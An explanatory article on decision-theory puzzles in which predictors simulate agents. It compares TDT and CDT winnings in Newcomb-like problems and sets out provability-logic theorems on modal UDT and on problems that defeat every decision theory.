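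Names don't help Alice, either. Whichever program the predictor simulates, that program can't distinguish itself from the simulation, and it wins less than the others do. The predictor can also keep the name to itself. Suppose there are N equally common names, and the predictor says only that it drew one at random and simulated a TDT program with that name. If Bob thinks that only programs called Bob are linked to him, then taking one box raises the chance that his box is full by 1/N. He should take one box if

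$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{N} > 1{,}000,$$

which is true only when there are fewer than 1,000 names. If there are more, he takes both boxes. The programs with other names reason in the same way, so the opaque box is always empty and each of them wins $1,000. Programs that ignored their names would each have won $1,000,000.

Favourite numbers could help in Problem 2. Suppose half of all TDT agents always take box 1 and the other half always take box 2. If the predictor simulated an agent who always takes box 1, the other nine boxes tie at zero probability of being chosen, and the money goes into box 2. If it simulated one who always takes box 2, the money goes into box 1. A TDT player therefore wins if her favourite differs from the simulated agent's, which happens half the time. A CDT player can deduce only that the money is in box 1 or box 2, so she also wins half the time, and neither has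 an advantage. But the predictor can restore the CDT player's advantage by simulating agents who haven't yet been assigned a favourite. They take box 1 in half the runs and box 2 in the other half, so the money goes into box 3, which a CDT player takes and no TDT agent does.

drnickbone also asked whether a TDT agent who expected to meet these problems would want to turn herself into a CDT agent. This would be awkward, because TDT's followers are never supposed to want another theory. One commenter answered that the simulated agent would change theories too and then take both boxes, which would leave the player with $1,000. That is true if the simulated agent also has the chance to change. If the player changes in advance, and the predictor simulates a TDT agent who hasn't, she wins $1,001,000.

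### When either theory may be the one simulated

drnickbone discussed strategies of this sort in a follow-up post, *Sneaky Strategies for TDT*, and warned that small changes to the problems would defeat them. A commenter in the original thread describes one of the variants from that post. The predictor tosses a fair coin. After heads it simulates a CDT agent facing this problem, and after tails it simulates a TDT agent. In either case, it puts the million in the player's opaque box if the simulated agent took one box.

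The commenter assumes that CDT agents take both boxes and TDT agents take one. The opaque box is then full half the time, whoever is playing. TDT players win $500,000 on average and CDT players win $501,000, because they also take the $1,000. The commenter gives $500,500 for CDT players, which must be a slip, since the $1,000 is always there. The table shows the average winnings of someone who follows one of two theories, each of which the predictor is equally likely to simulate.

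| | The other theory takes one box | The other theory takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Her theory takes one box | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Her theory takes both | $501,000 | $1,000 |

A theory that takes one box earns its followers $499,000 more than it would by taking both, whatever the other theory recommends. TDT couldn't improve its result by imitating CDT, because everybody would then win $1,000. CDT comes out ahead because TDT's choice fills the box for CDT players half the time, while CDT's choice leaves the box empty for TDT players half the time. One commenter said that CDT makes a stupid mistake here and happens to lose less money from it than TDT does. Another distinguished winning as much as you can, which TDT does, from winning more than every other possible agent, which it doesn't.

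The predictor doesn't single out either theory in this variant. Both kinds of player hear the same announcement, and each has the same chance of being the copy. So unequal information can't be the whole explanation of how TDT comes to lose. A biased coin makes this clearer. Let r be the probability that the predictor simulates a TDT agent. As long as r is above 0.001, TDT agents do best to take one box, and the average winnings are

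$$W_{\text{TDT}} = 1{,}000{,}000\,r, \qquad W_{\text{CDT}} = 1{,}000{,}000\,r + 1{,}000.$$

When r = 1, this is Problem 1, in which the CDT player has the advantage of being certain that she isn't the copy. She doesn't have this advantage when r = 1/2, but she wins $1,000 more than the TDT player in both cases.

The calculation assumes, however, that a CDT player ignores the possibility that she is the copy. If the coin is fair, her credence in being the copy should be a quarter or a third, depending on how she counts. As shown earlier, any credence above 1/1001 gives her a causal reason to take one box, provided she cares about the original's winnings. The simulated agent then takes one box however the coin lands, and players of both kinds win $1,000,000. In Problem 1 the same CDT player still wins $1,001,000, because there she knows that she isn't the copy. So CDT agents who consider that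 they might be the copy, and who care about the original, win more than TDT agents only when they have information that TDT agents lack.

### A losing problem for every theory

Problem 1 works only against theories that take one box. If the predictor simulated a CDT agent who took both, the opaque box would be empty, and players of every kind would take both boxes and win $1,000. But a commenter in *Problematic Problems for TDT* showed that Problem 2 can be adapted to work against any theory, here called XDT. The predictor simulates XDT agents and puts the money in the box they are least likely to take. An XDT player wins at most 10% of the time, by the same inequality as before. A player who follows another theory and has enough computing power can simulate an XDT agent herself, find the right box and always win.

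It isn't always clear what the simulated agent would do. drnickbone wondered whether a simulated CDT agent might try to simulate itself and never reach a decision. Its probability of taking each box would then be zero, so the predictor would put the money in box 1. A CDT player might work this out and take box 1, but then the simulated agent should have done so too. Whatever CDT recommends, CDT agents can't win more than 10% of the time.

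The commenter concluded that there may be no best decision theory, and compared this with Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Others thought that conclusion premature. If every theory loses its own version of Problem 2, these losses may not favour any of them, and the best theory could still be the one that does best on everything else. A rule that a predictor may simulate the player, but not a follower of some fixed theory, might also exclude such problems. But a predictor might carry out a computation equivalent to TDT without any part of it being labelled "TDT", and it may be impossible to detect this.

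Another commenter proposed a problem that the rule would still allow. The predictor simulates whoever is playing and puts $100 in whichever of two boxes the simulated player doesn't choose. A player can win at most half the time, by choosing at random in a way that the simulation doesn't reproduce. The problem is equally hard for followers of every theory.

### Two theorems in provability logic

The thread's argument is informal, and some of its participants complained that without definitions nobody could check it. Later forum posts supplied the definitions, using what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* describes as a logic for studying what theories of arithmetic can express about their own provability. *A primer on provability logic* gives the background. Here provability means provability in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers.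 The definitions are as follows:

- An agent is a list of sentences, one for each possible act. The logic can prove that exactly one of them is true, though not always which one.
- A decision problem is a list of sentences, one for each possible outcome from best to worst, with blanks where the agent's sentences go. Again, the logic can prove that exactly one of them is true.
- A decision theory is a list of sentences about acts, with blanks for the outcomes. It may mention the outcomes only in statements about what is provable, so the agent can reason about the problem but can't run it, which could start a regress.

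Any such theory has a definite act and outcome in any such problem. A problem is provably extensional if we can prove in the logic that it is extensional.

A theorem from January 2015 makes the commenter's claim precise. For every decision theory T of this kind, with at least two acts and two outcomes to consider, there is a provably extensional problem in which T gets only the second-best outcome and some other theory gets the best. The problem compares the player's act with the act T chooses in the same problem. The player gets the second-best outcome if the acts match and the best outcome if they differ. The problem is extensional because the player's act matters only through this comparison. An agent that always takes some act other than T's gets the best outcome without any reasoning.

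These agents have no credences, so uncertainty about whether they are copies can't be why T loses. They would lose even if they knew they were players. This is another reason to doubt that unequal information explains every such result. But a follower of T couldn't have done better by choosing differently, because if T recommended a different act, the problem would reward every act except that one.

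A theorem from November 2014 is more encouraging. It concerns modal UDT, a version of updateless decision theory written in this logic. An agent that follows it goes through the outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it searches its possible acts for one that it can prove leads to that outcome, and it takes the first such act it finds. If it never finds a proof, it takes a default act. According to the theorem, for every provably extensional problem there is a true sentence φ such that modal UDT, given φ as an extra axiom, gets the best outcome available to any agent.

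φ can be a complete list of what each act leads to. Since the problem is provably extensional, modal UDT can then prove that the best act leads to the best available outcome. It can't first find a proof that some act leads to an even better outcome. If it did, it would take that act and, because PA and φ are true, get an outcome that no agent can get.

The two theorems are compatible because the 2015 theorem fixes a theory, including any extra axioms, before constructing a problem that defeats it, while the 2014 theorem fixes a problem before adding the axioms needed to solve it. Modal UDT with φ added is itself a decision theory, so another problem defeats it, and a further axiom solves that problem.

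The extra axioms for every problem can come from a single series of increasingly strong statements, which begins "PA doesn't prove a contradiction" and "PA doesn't prove that it proves a contradiction". For any given problem, every statement far enough along the series is strong enough. A stronger version of the theorem shows that, in a provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as any rival theory if modal UDT's axioms can prove what the rival does and what outcome the rival gets. This suggests that when modal UDT loses, its axioms are too weak to prove some mathematical fact it needs, and its way of choosing may not be at fault.

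The theorems assume an agent that can do more than any real agent could. Modal UDT has to know when no proof exists, which no program can always find out. The 2014 theorem also covers only provably extensional problems. It therefore applies to predictors that run the agent and use her answer, but not, in general, to predictors that try to prove what she will do. No theory of this form does as well as possible in both of two simple problems with predictors that rely on proofs. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* adds that a version of modal UDT that escalates through a series of proof searches can do worse than an agent that always takes the same act.
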